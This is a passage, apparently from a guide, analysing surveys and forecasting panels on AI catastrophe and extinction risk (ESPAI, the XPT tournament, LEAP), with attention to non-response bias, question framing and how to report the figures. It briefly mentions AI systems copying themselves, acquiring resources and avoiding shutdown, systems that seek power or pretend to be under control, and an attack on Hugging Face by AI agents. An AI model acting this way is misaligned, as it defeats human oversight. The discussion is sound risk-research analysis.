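The researchers also used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, which implies that other researchers were at least 1.5 times as likely to reply. Response rates can therefore differ by more than the critical ratio of 1.38. Here the difference had little effect on the result, because respondents from industry and academia both gave a median of 5%. People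 in Asia also replied less often than average, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so a better balance between regions would have raised the result.

Experience had a slight effect in the opposite direction. Among respondents who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, so the group's median was just below 5%. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were less likely than average to reply, but those who did answered much like everyone else. These comparisons can't rule out that researchers' opinions affected whether they replied, because the organisers can look up a non-respondent's employer but not their views on extinction.

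In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 did so, and two of them said they feared consequences of such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. AI Impacts estimates that perhaps 10% of non-respondents decline for reasons related to their opinions, though it thinks even this unlikely. If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents were sceptics of this kind and the rest resembled the respondents, the worried share would be 53% and the median would still be 5%. If the proportion were two in 12, the worried share would be just under half. Twelve people are far too few to show which figure is closer to the truth.

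A better test would be to pay some researchers much more than $50, as AI Impacts suggests. If that raised the response rate to, say, 40% and the median stayed at 5%, there would be much less reason to worry about the people who still didn't answer.

### Objections to the questions and the funding

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The question on long-run effects does require that assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and their medians were the same as or higher than the median for the long-run question.

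Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. Sixteen minutes for the whole survey is too little time for one. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. His objection is harder to answer, because respondents who imagine different systems, in different decades, doing different things are not estimating the same risk, and their median does not describe any single scenario. But specifying a cause seems to create another problem, since the median was higher for the question that specified loss of control.

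Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might have put more emphasis on discrimination or surveillance. Mitchell ignored her own invitation, as she does most requests from strangers, and suspects that busy senior people are under-represented. The citation data support her suspicion about who replied, but they don't show a large effect on the answers.

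The funding raises a different suspicion. Grace and colleagues disclose that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the research. According to Scientific American, backers of AI Impacts have also supported campaigns about existential risk from AI and are connected with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it doesn't need to please anyone. Much of the funding also went to the $50 payments, which were meant to reduce bias.

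The reply is fairly convincing about the answers, because the organisers registered their analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so critics can recalculate every median. It is less convincing about the choice of topics. An organisation with other funders might have asked four questions about job losses and one about extinction, and the headlines would then have been different. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether researchers think AI could end humanity. That is reasonable, but an assistant shouldn't assume that researchers consider a topic the most urgent just because a survey asks about it.

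### How the choice of experts changes the answer

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risks surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the ESPAI median. The organisers warn that the sample is skewed towards people who already took these risks seriously. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers include the risk from nuclear war and pandemics. An assistant that reported "AI safety leaders put the risk from AI at 25%" would misstate the question and omit the skew in the sample.

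Self-selection can raise the figure further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event with a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The researchers attribute the gap with ESPAI to who chose to attend, changes in the question, and AI progress since 2023.

Grace and colleagues cite a lower figure from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which covered people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the venues that ESPAI used. About 20% of those invited took part, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. ESPAI's median was 5% both before and after 2019, so the difference may reflect details of the sample and the survey more than a change of opinion.

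The largest of these surveys seems at first to contradict ESPAI. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran in summer 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not".

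The figures Tech Brew reported are compatible with ESPAI's. A researcher who gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance and good outcomes a 60% chance could easily say that the benefits exceed the risks, and ESPAI found many such people among its optimists. Asking whether benefits exceed risks shows whether someone's expectations are positive on balance, but not how likely they think the worst outcome is.

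O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is also more vulnerable to non-response bias. AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, puts the survey's response rate at 4% and says the team excluded about 20% of completed surveys. A critic who dismisses ESPAI because 85% of researchers didn't respond can't consistently prefer a survey with a 96% non-response rate. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks. By the formula above, people with that view would make up only half of the field if they were 1.17 times as likely to reply as everyone else, which would mean response rates of 4.3% and 3.7%.

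Two other surveys from 2025 covered attitudes and policy more than probabilities of disaster. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences, and 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research received 475 replies, mostly from academics. About three-quarters thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, and 70% opposed halting research towards it until it could be fully controlled. An assistant can use these results to show that many experts are hopeful or doubt the more dramatic forecasts, but neither survey gives a probability that could replace the 5%.

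Employees of AI companies also have their own selection effects. In "The AI expectations gap", published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff see unreleased models, which gives them information that outsiders lack. They also chose to work at a company whose success depends on such predictions, and may own shares in it. If Anthropic's assistant cited them only as "experts", readers would not learn that they work for the assistant's developer.

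Researchers at the large laboratories may differ from the rest of the field in ways that ESPAI can't detect. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth. ESPAI found the same median in industry and academia, perhaps because "industry" includes thousands of people who don't work on the most advanced models.

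Survey results depend as much on how catastrophe is defined as on who is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. That is a higher chance over a much shorter time than the 5% over an unlimited period, but the examples of a catastrophic outcome included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than human extinction.

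An assistant could thus quote 2%, 5%, 25% or about 50% and attribute each to a real survey. ESPAI is the best of these sources for the views of AI researchers in general, because its organisers defined the population in advance and tried to contact all of it. The summit survey is more relevant for the views of specialists in existential risk.

### How old the answers are

Respondents to the 2023 survey answered in October of that year, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Their answers are now more than three years old. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that the conditions behind such estimates changed dramatically in a single year, as AI systems became much better at working autonomously, hacking and speeding up AI research.

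An assistant shouldn't adjust an old survey's risk figure upwards by guesswork, because researchers can come to expect AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents brought forward their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

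In October 2025 AI Impacts said the results of its 2024 survey were "coming soon", and it has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts' website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. An assistant should no longer present the 2023 survey as the latest ESPAI, but the 2024 answers are also about two years old and predate the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026.

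AI researchers' views may have shifted since the 2023 ESPAI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. But the two surveys used different questions and samples. A researcher who wants the leading companies to slow down but hopes for faster progress in medical AI could favour a slowdown in one survey and faster progress in the other. Measuring how much opinion has changed since 2023 would require asking the old questions of a new sample drawn in the same way.

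## Experiments on how probabilities are asked for and understood

Changing the wording of a question can shift AI researchers' answers by decades, and readers make further errors when interpreting the results. When an assistant quotes an expert estimate, the number therefore depends partly on how the question was asked, and the user may misinterpret it.

### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 ESPAI asked different random groups of researchers when machines would outperform people at everything. One version asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every occupation. Grace and colleagues calculated a 50% chance by 2047 from 1,714 answers about tasks, but by 2116 from 774 answers about occupations.

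An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If respondents had the same event in mind, the 69-year gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers although the content stayed the same. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what caused the gap and caution that the questions differed in other ways. Only the tasks version included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Only the occupations version began with questions about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about which job would be among the last to be automated.

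The assumption about disruption probably explains little of the gap. If a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a war or other disaster will prevent such machines from ever existing, her overall probability reaches 50% when her probability without a disaster reaches 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. Using the 56% point of her forecast instead of the 50% point would delay her date, but seldom by 69 years. The question about the last job seems more likely to matter, because it gives respondents a particular obstacle to think about just before they estimate when full automation will arrive.

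The disagreement is also smaller than the two dates suggest. The combined forecasts reached a 10% chance in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, ten years apart. When many respondents think an event could be a century or more away, the combined probability rises slowly, so a modest difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in dates.

Respondents to the survey also estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the calculation ignores acceleration and treats each area separately.

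The wording of a question can even reverse a trend. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164. In the 2023 survey, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. An assistant can safely say that researchers' forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but not that they had been moving earlier since 2016.

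Some changes of wording do not affect survey answers. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half the respondents saw an additional example of such research, about bias in AI systems, and this made no difference to the results.

### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts also tested two ways of asking for the same forecast. It asked half of the respondents for the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. It asked the other half how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with settled beliefs would produce the same forecast either way.

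Respondents who received fixed years put the 50% date for machines that can do every task 34 years away, while those who received fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Both groups answered about the same event, defined the same way and with the same assumption about disruption, so this difference is better evidence of a framing effect than the gap between tasks and occupations. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

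It isn't known why the format changes people's answers, but each one could push them in a different direction. Respondents asked to name the year by which an event has a 90% chance of happening must accept that it will probably happen, and can express doubt only by choosing a distant year. If they are asked for the probability that it happens within ten years, they can give a low number. They may also take the years listed in the question as a sign of which dates the organisers consider reasonable.

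The published date of 2047 combines the two formats. Fixed probabilities alone would have given about 2040, and fixed years alone about 2057. An assistant that quotes 2047 is therefore quoting a compromise between two groups whose answers differed by 17 years because of how the question was asked. The combined forecast from 2022 was 37 years away, further off than even the later of these two dates, so opinion changed between the surveys by more than this framing effect could explain.

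Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. If a seemingly unimportant change in the question shifts the answers this much, the average answer to either version is a poor guide to the truth. They did not vary the numerical format of the extinction questions, which all asked for a probability.

### One in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute varied the format of a question about extinction, and the answers changed far more than any date in ESPAI. Karger and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, their report on the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Alongside the tournament, they surveyed 912 college graduates. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, says the graduates came largely from the UK and the US.

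The graduates first estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, members of the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Before answering, they saw ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for a person dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States.

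| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Later accounts of the experiment don't always separate the two rows. Grace and colleagues describe the result as about risks from AI, while AI Impacts refers only to extinction probabilities. Both descriptions fit the data, because the drop was close to a factor of a million in both rows. But an assistant that gave 1 in 15 million as the public's estimate of the risk from AI would be quoting the wrong figure.

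The difference matters for any practical use of the numbers. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. People who had just read about lightning and the chance of a newborn becoming president might have given a tiny percentage too, because the examples reminded them how small a probability can be. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to four groups, which would answer in percentages or as 1-in-X, with or without examples. If only the groups with examples gave tiny answers, the choice of examples would explain the difference, not the answer format.

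The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave their estimates only in the usual format. They may be less easily swayed, since most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a much weaker effect would matter. A drop by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

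### Katja Grace's reply

Critics of ESPAI have used this result to suggest that researchers who write "5%" really mean a tiny probability. Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it's hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and if 5% means less than 1%, it's unclear what those answers mean. She accepts that some answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, but this would not affect the median.

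This reply deals well with rounding, but the graduates' answers are a problem for it. Their median for extinction was also 5%, which rounding explains no better than it explains the researchers' figure. Yet people from the same sample gave 1 in 15 million when the institute asked differently. They may not have had a definite number in mind on either occasion. Someone who believes only that extinction is "possible but unlikely" has to turn that impression into a number, and both 5% and 1 in 15 million may seem to fit.

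Grace also notes that the effect has been observed only once, to her knowledge, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. If comparing extinction with other rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, she would expect researchers who had thought more about the subject to give lower numbers, but in ESPAI their numbers were similar or somewhat higher. That is relevant evidence, but people who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to think about it at length, which would raise that group's estimates however reflection affected them.

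### Which format is likelier to be right

The graduates' figure of 1 in 15 million looks too low for extinction from any cause. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which corresponds to roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period, the time from the tournament to 2100. That is over 1,000 times the graduates' figure. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, which should lower their risk, but they also have nuclear weapons, which raise it.

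No such record exists for AI, but there is a different reason to doubt 1 in 30 million. A person's probability has to allow for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose someone gives the more worried experts a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and those experts put the risk at 10%. That possibility alone contributes 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the graduates' answer. To defend 1 in 30 million, a person would have to be almost completely certain that the worried experts are wrong.

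However, people can give percentages that are far too high, even for risks whose true rate is known. In an American survey that Fischhoff, Parker and colleagues analysed in *Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events* (2000), teenagers put their chance of dying within the next year at nearly 20% on average, though fewer than 1 in 1,000 teenagers die in a year.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post co-written with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. The same would apply to extinction, so asking about it in a survey could raise people's estimates. Giving them examples of other rare events might correct this or push their estimates too low.

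These arguments make the percentages a better rough guide than the 1-in-X answers, but they don't show whether the risk is nearer 2% or 0.1%. Morris describes planned tests that could help, in which skilled forecasters would judge very unlikely events in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities, and would compare risks with familiar ones such as lightning strikes. No results seem to have appeared. Until they do, there is little reason to treat differences between very small estimates of extinction risk as meaningful.

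Researchers could run a similar test on language models within a day. Kauk used a single English prompt that asked for a number between 0 and 1, so nobody knows whether the models would still answer 10% if asked for odds of 1 in X. His question was identical to ESPAI's, but his prompt also listed four possible causes of catastrophe, including AI systems that seek power or pretend to be under control, which may have raised the answers. When ESPAI named loss of control as the cause, the researchers' median was 10% instead of 5%. Part of the difference between the models and the researchers could therefore come from the prompt.

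### When 50% means "no idea"

An answer of 50% can be ambiguous, because "fifty-fifty" is also an everyday expression for not knowing. When researchers ask people to write down a probability, an unusually large number write 50, and many seem to mean that they have no idea rather than that the event has an even chance of happening (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, 1999). Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reported in 2002 that people do this less when they mark their answer on a printed scale from 0% to 100%. They also developed a way to correct existing data for the excess 50s and applied it to estimates by experts on groundwater pollution, so the problem affects experts as well as the public.

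ESPAI's respondents typed their own numbers for the extinction questions, which is the format most open to this error. Suppose a tenth of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general extinction question wrote 50% to mean "no idea". Removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to

(16.2 − 0.1 × 50) / 0.9 ≈ 12.4%.

The median would hardly change. Removing a tenth of all the answers, all from the upper half, would put the new median at the old 45th percentile, which AI Impacts reports was also 5% for the extinction questions combined. Uninformative answers of 50% are therefore a bigger problem for an assistant that quotes the mean than for one that quotes the median.

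Respondents to the Harvard audience survey may have been more likely than ESPAI's to give a middle answer because they didn't know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* replaced ESPAI's open question with seven ranges and labelled the middle one, 40–60%, "roughly a coin flip". That is a natural choice for someone who doesn't know, and it was the median answer before the event. Respondents' average confidence in their answers was 2.7 on a scale from 1 ("pure guess") to 5 (complete certainty).

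Everyone who thought the risk was below 5%, whether 4% or one in a billion, also had to choose the same option, labelled "very unlikely or impossible", while six options covered the rest. The survey also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes some of the ways people might prevent a catastrophe. Because respondents were not randomly assigned to the two versions, it is impossible to say how much of the gap between this audience and ESPAI's respondents comes from the form of the question.

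### How readers understand likelihood

Readers can misunderstand even a well-elicited probability when an assistant puts it into words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave American volunteers sentences from an IPCC report that contained terms from its likelihood scale, such as "very likely", which the IPCC uses for a probability of at least 90%. The volunteers took these terms to mean something much less certain than the IPCC intended. Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions helped only a little, but putting the numerical range beside the term in the sentence helped more.

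Budescu and colleagues repeated the study with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. People everywhere interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and including numerical ranges in the text reduced the error.

For AI risk, this error would tend to make a catastrophe sound more probable than the experts meant. If an assistant reports the researchers' 5% only as "very unlikely", a user might take it to mean 20% or 30% and would have no way to notice the mistake. The phrase can still help someone who finds percentages hard to interpret, as long as the number appears beside it.

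*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) points out that people may react differently to a 5% chance, a 1 in 20 chance and 5 people out of every 100, although all three are the same risk. It suggests that frequencies may be more useful for probabilities below 1%, which would need decimals as percentages. It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers take the larger denominator for the larger risk. In that format, the tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, would become 1 in 263 and 1 in 33. A user could compare "about 4 in 1,000" and "30 in 1,000" more easily.

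Pighin and colleagues found in 2011 that people judge a medical risk to be greater when they read it as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000". This may help explain the graduates' tiny answers. If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming, someone expressing a faint worry as "1 in X" has to choose a much larger X, whereas "0.1%" already sounds small.

Researchers have argued for almost three decades about whether people reason better with frequencies or probabilities, and *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) concludes that it is unclear which format, if any, communicates risk best. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using more than one format. An assistant can do this briefly by writing "5%, or 5 chances in 100".

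In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating the uncertainty around a number reduced trust in it only slightly, and that vague verbal statements reduced trust more than numerical ranges did. Their topics included unemployment and migration figures, where the ranges were far narrower than the 0% to 70% that covers most researchers' estimates of AI risk, so users might react differently to an AI assistant's answer with a range that wide.

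### Telling people what experts think

Many experiments have tested whether people change their minds when they learn that experts agree. In a typical one, van der Linden and colleagues (2015) told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that people are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points.

Messages about scientific consensus change what people think experts believe much more than they change what people believe themselves. A meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. On average, the messages raised perceived scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12. In a test with over 10,000 people in 27 countries, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) found that a message about the climate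 consensus slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but not support for public action.

These results don't transfer directly to AI risk, because all the messages reported near-unanimity about a fact, and AI researchers are not close to unanimous on the probability of catastrophe. The closest equivalent would be a message about priorities, such as the finding that 70% of respondents in the 2023 ESPAI wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. People might find a 70% majority much less persuasive than a 97% majority.

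Describing disagreement can also mislead. Koehler (2016) showed people how many experts in a panel took each side of economic questions. Those who also read a comment from an expert on each side were worse at telling questions on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they were divided, although everyone saw the same counts. An assistant that answers every question about AI by quoting one worried expert and one sceptic could create the same confusion, making well-documented misuse, such as AI-assisted fraud, seem as disputed as the risk of human extinction.

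Some experiments have tested how people's views of AI risk change. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the US and the UK and found that headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. After the Harvard event, the audience's median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. That study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree.

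Neither study tested a message about what experts as a group believe. No published experiment seems to have told people that the median AI researcher gives 5%, with or without the range, and then measured what they took the figure to mean or how it changed their own view. Developers could run such an experiment more easily than anyone else, using their assistants' users, but users would have more reason to trust the results if outsiders designed it.

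### What to state with a figure

An assistant can prevent many of these misunderstandings by describing the question along with the answer. For the 2023 survey it might say: "AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI will ever cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Half gave 5% or less, but 47% gave at least 10%." The second sentence shows the disagreement in a form that is hard to misread, and would keep a user from assuming that most answers were close to 5%.

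When an assistant reports a forecast date, the definition of the milestone matters most. "Researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" leaves out that this is a 50% chance, that it refers to every task, and that the same survey gave 2116 for every occupation. If the assistant has room for only one more clause, it should add the second date, because the user would not learn from a general warning about uncertainty that a different definition can move the answer by 69 years.

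The format of the question matters more when an assistant compares two figures than when it quotes one. Someone could place the researchers' 5% beside the graduates' 1 in 30 million and conclude that experts are more than a million times as worried as the public. But when graduates were asked for a percentage, their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Even that comparison is inexact, because the ESPAI question also covered disempowerment and had no end date. An assistant should compare estimates only if they were given in the same format, or else tell the user that the formats differed.

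## Forecasting panels and their record

ESPAI's respondents spent a median of 16 minutes on the whole survey. Forecasting panels usually demand more of participants, who may work for months, earn money for accuracy and have to explain their numbers to people who disagree. An assistant might therefore expect their estimates to be better. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two such panels on AI risk, the XPT tournament in 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. Some of their short-range forecasts can now be checked against events.

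### How the XPT worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Later they discussed them in mixed teams, and finally they saw another team's forecasts and arguments. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

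Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward the forecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute in 2023, explains that it used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
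|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 1 in 3,300 (0.03%) | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

All the figures are medians. The AI experts' estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but it came from only 29 people. Users may also see the figures 6% and 1%, the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction from any cause. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, mistakenly gave these as the AI figures in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview.

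The choice of experts may have raised their estimates. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in a reader comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

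Participants who predicted other people's answers well tended to give lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth on this measure, which included only five experts, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. This could be a reason to trust the lower figures, but superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

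### Why discussion did not close the gap

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. Strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. That evidence concerns only the believers, but sceptics face equally little risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100.

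Participants who commented on the announcement gave more practical explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such a complex subject.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a more intensive discussion that the Forecasting Research Institute then held in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, wrote and talked by video. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention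 to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. One of the best short-term tests participants found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7 percentage point gap between a typical pair of them by only 1.2 points.

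Karger says in the interview that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A 1% chance of a 0.9-point increase is an expected increase of less than 0.01 percentage points. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't amount to that finding, but it would be a good reason to ask the sceptics again.

The two groups differed more about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. But they gave similar probabilities that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. They were also fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried, on whether AI would cause at least one of several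 very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population.

The dates rested on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and had more confidence in theoretical arguments with many steps. An assistant that quotes 0.38% and 3% could explain this in a sentence or two, and the user would learn more from that than from an average of the two figures.

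### LEAP's panel and its estimates of catastrophe

*Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves over three years. Because many of the same people answer each wave, the institute can measure how individuals change their minds, which ESPAI's organisers can't do by comparing the published results of different samples.

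LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" broadly. Its 277 expert respondents were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. An assistant shouldn't call them "AI researchers", since more than half are economists or work on policy.

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. They found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A range that included only the experts' best guesses would therefore be too narrow.

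In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for two scenarios. If progress up to 2030 is slow, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

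| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2% and 10% figures each assume a particular scenario, so neither is the experts' overall estimate. An overall estimate would depend on how likely each scenario is, including the moderate one between these two. The fivefold difference by 2100 doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 80%, because the experts may expect a world with rapid progress to differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation.

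AI experts in the XPT gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same size without assuming rapid progress, while LEAP's experts gave 10% in the rapid scenario. The two groups have different members, so the lower figure isn't evidence that anyone has become less worried.

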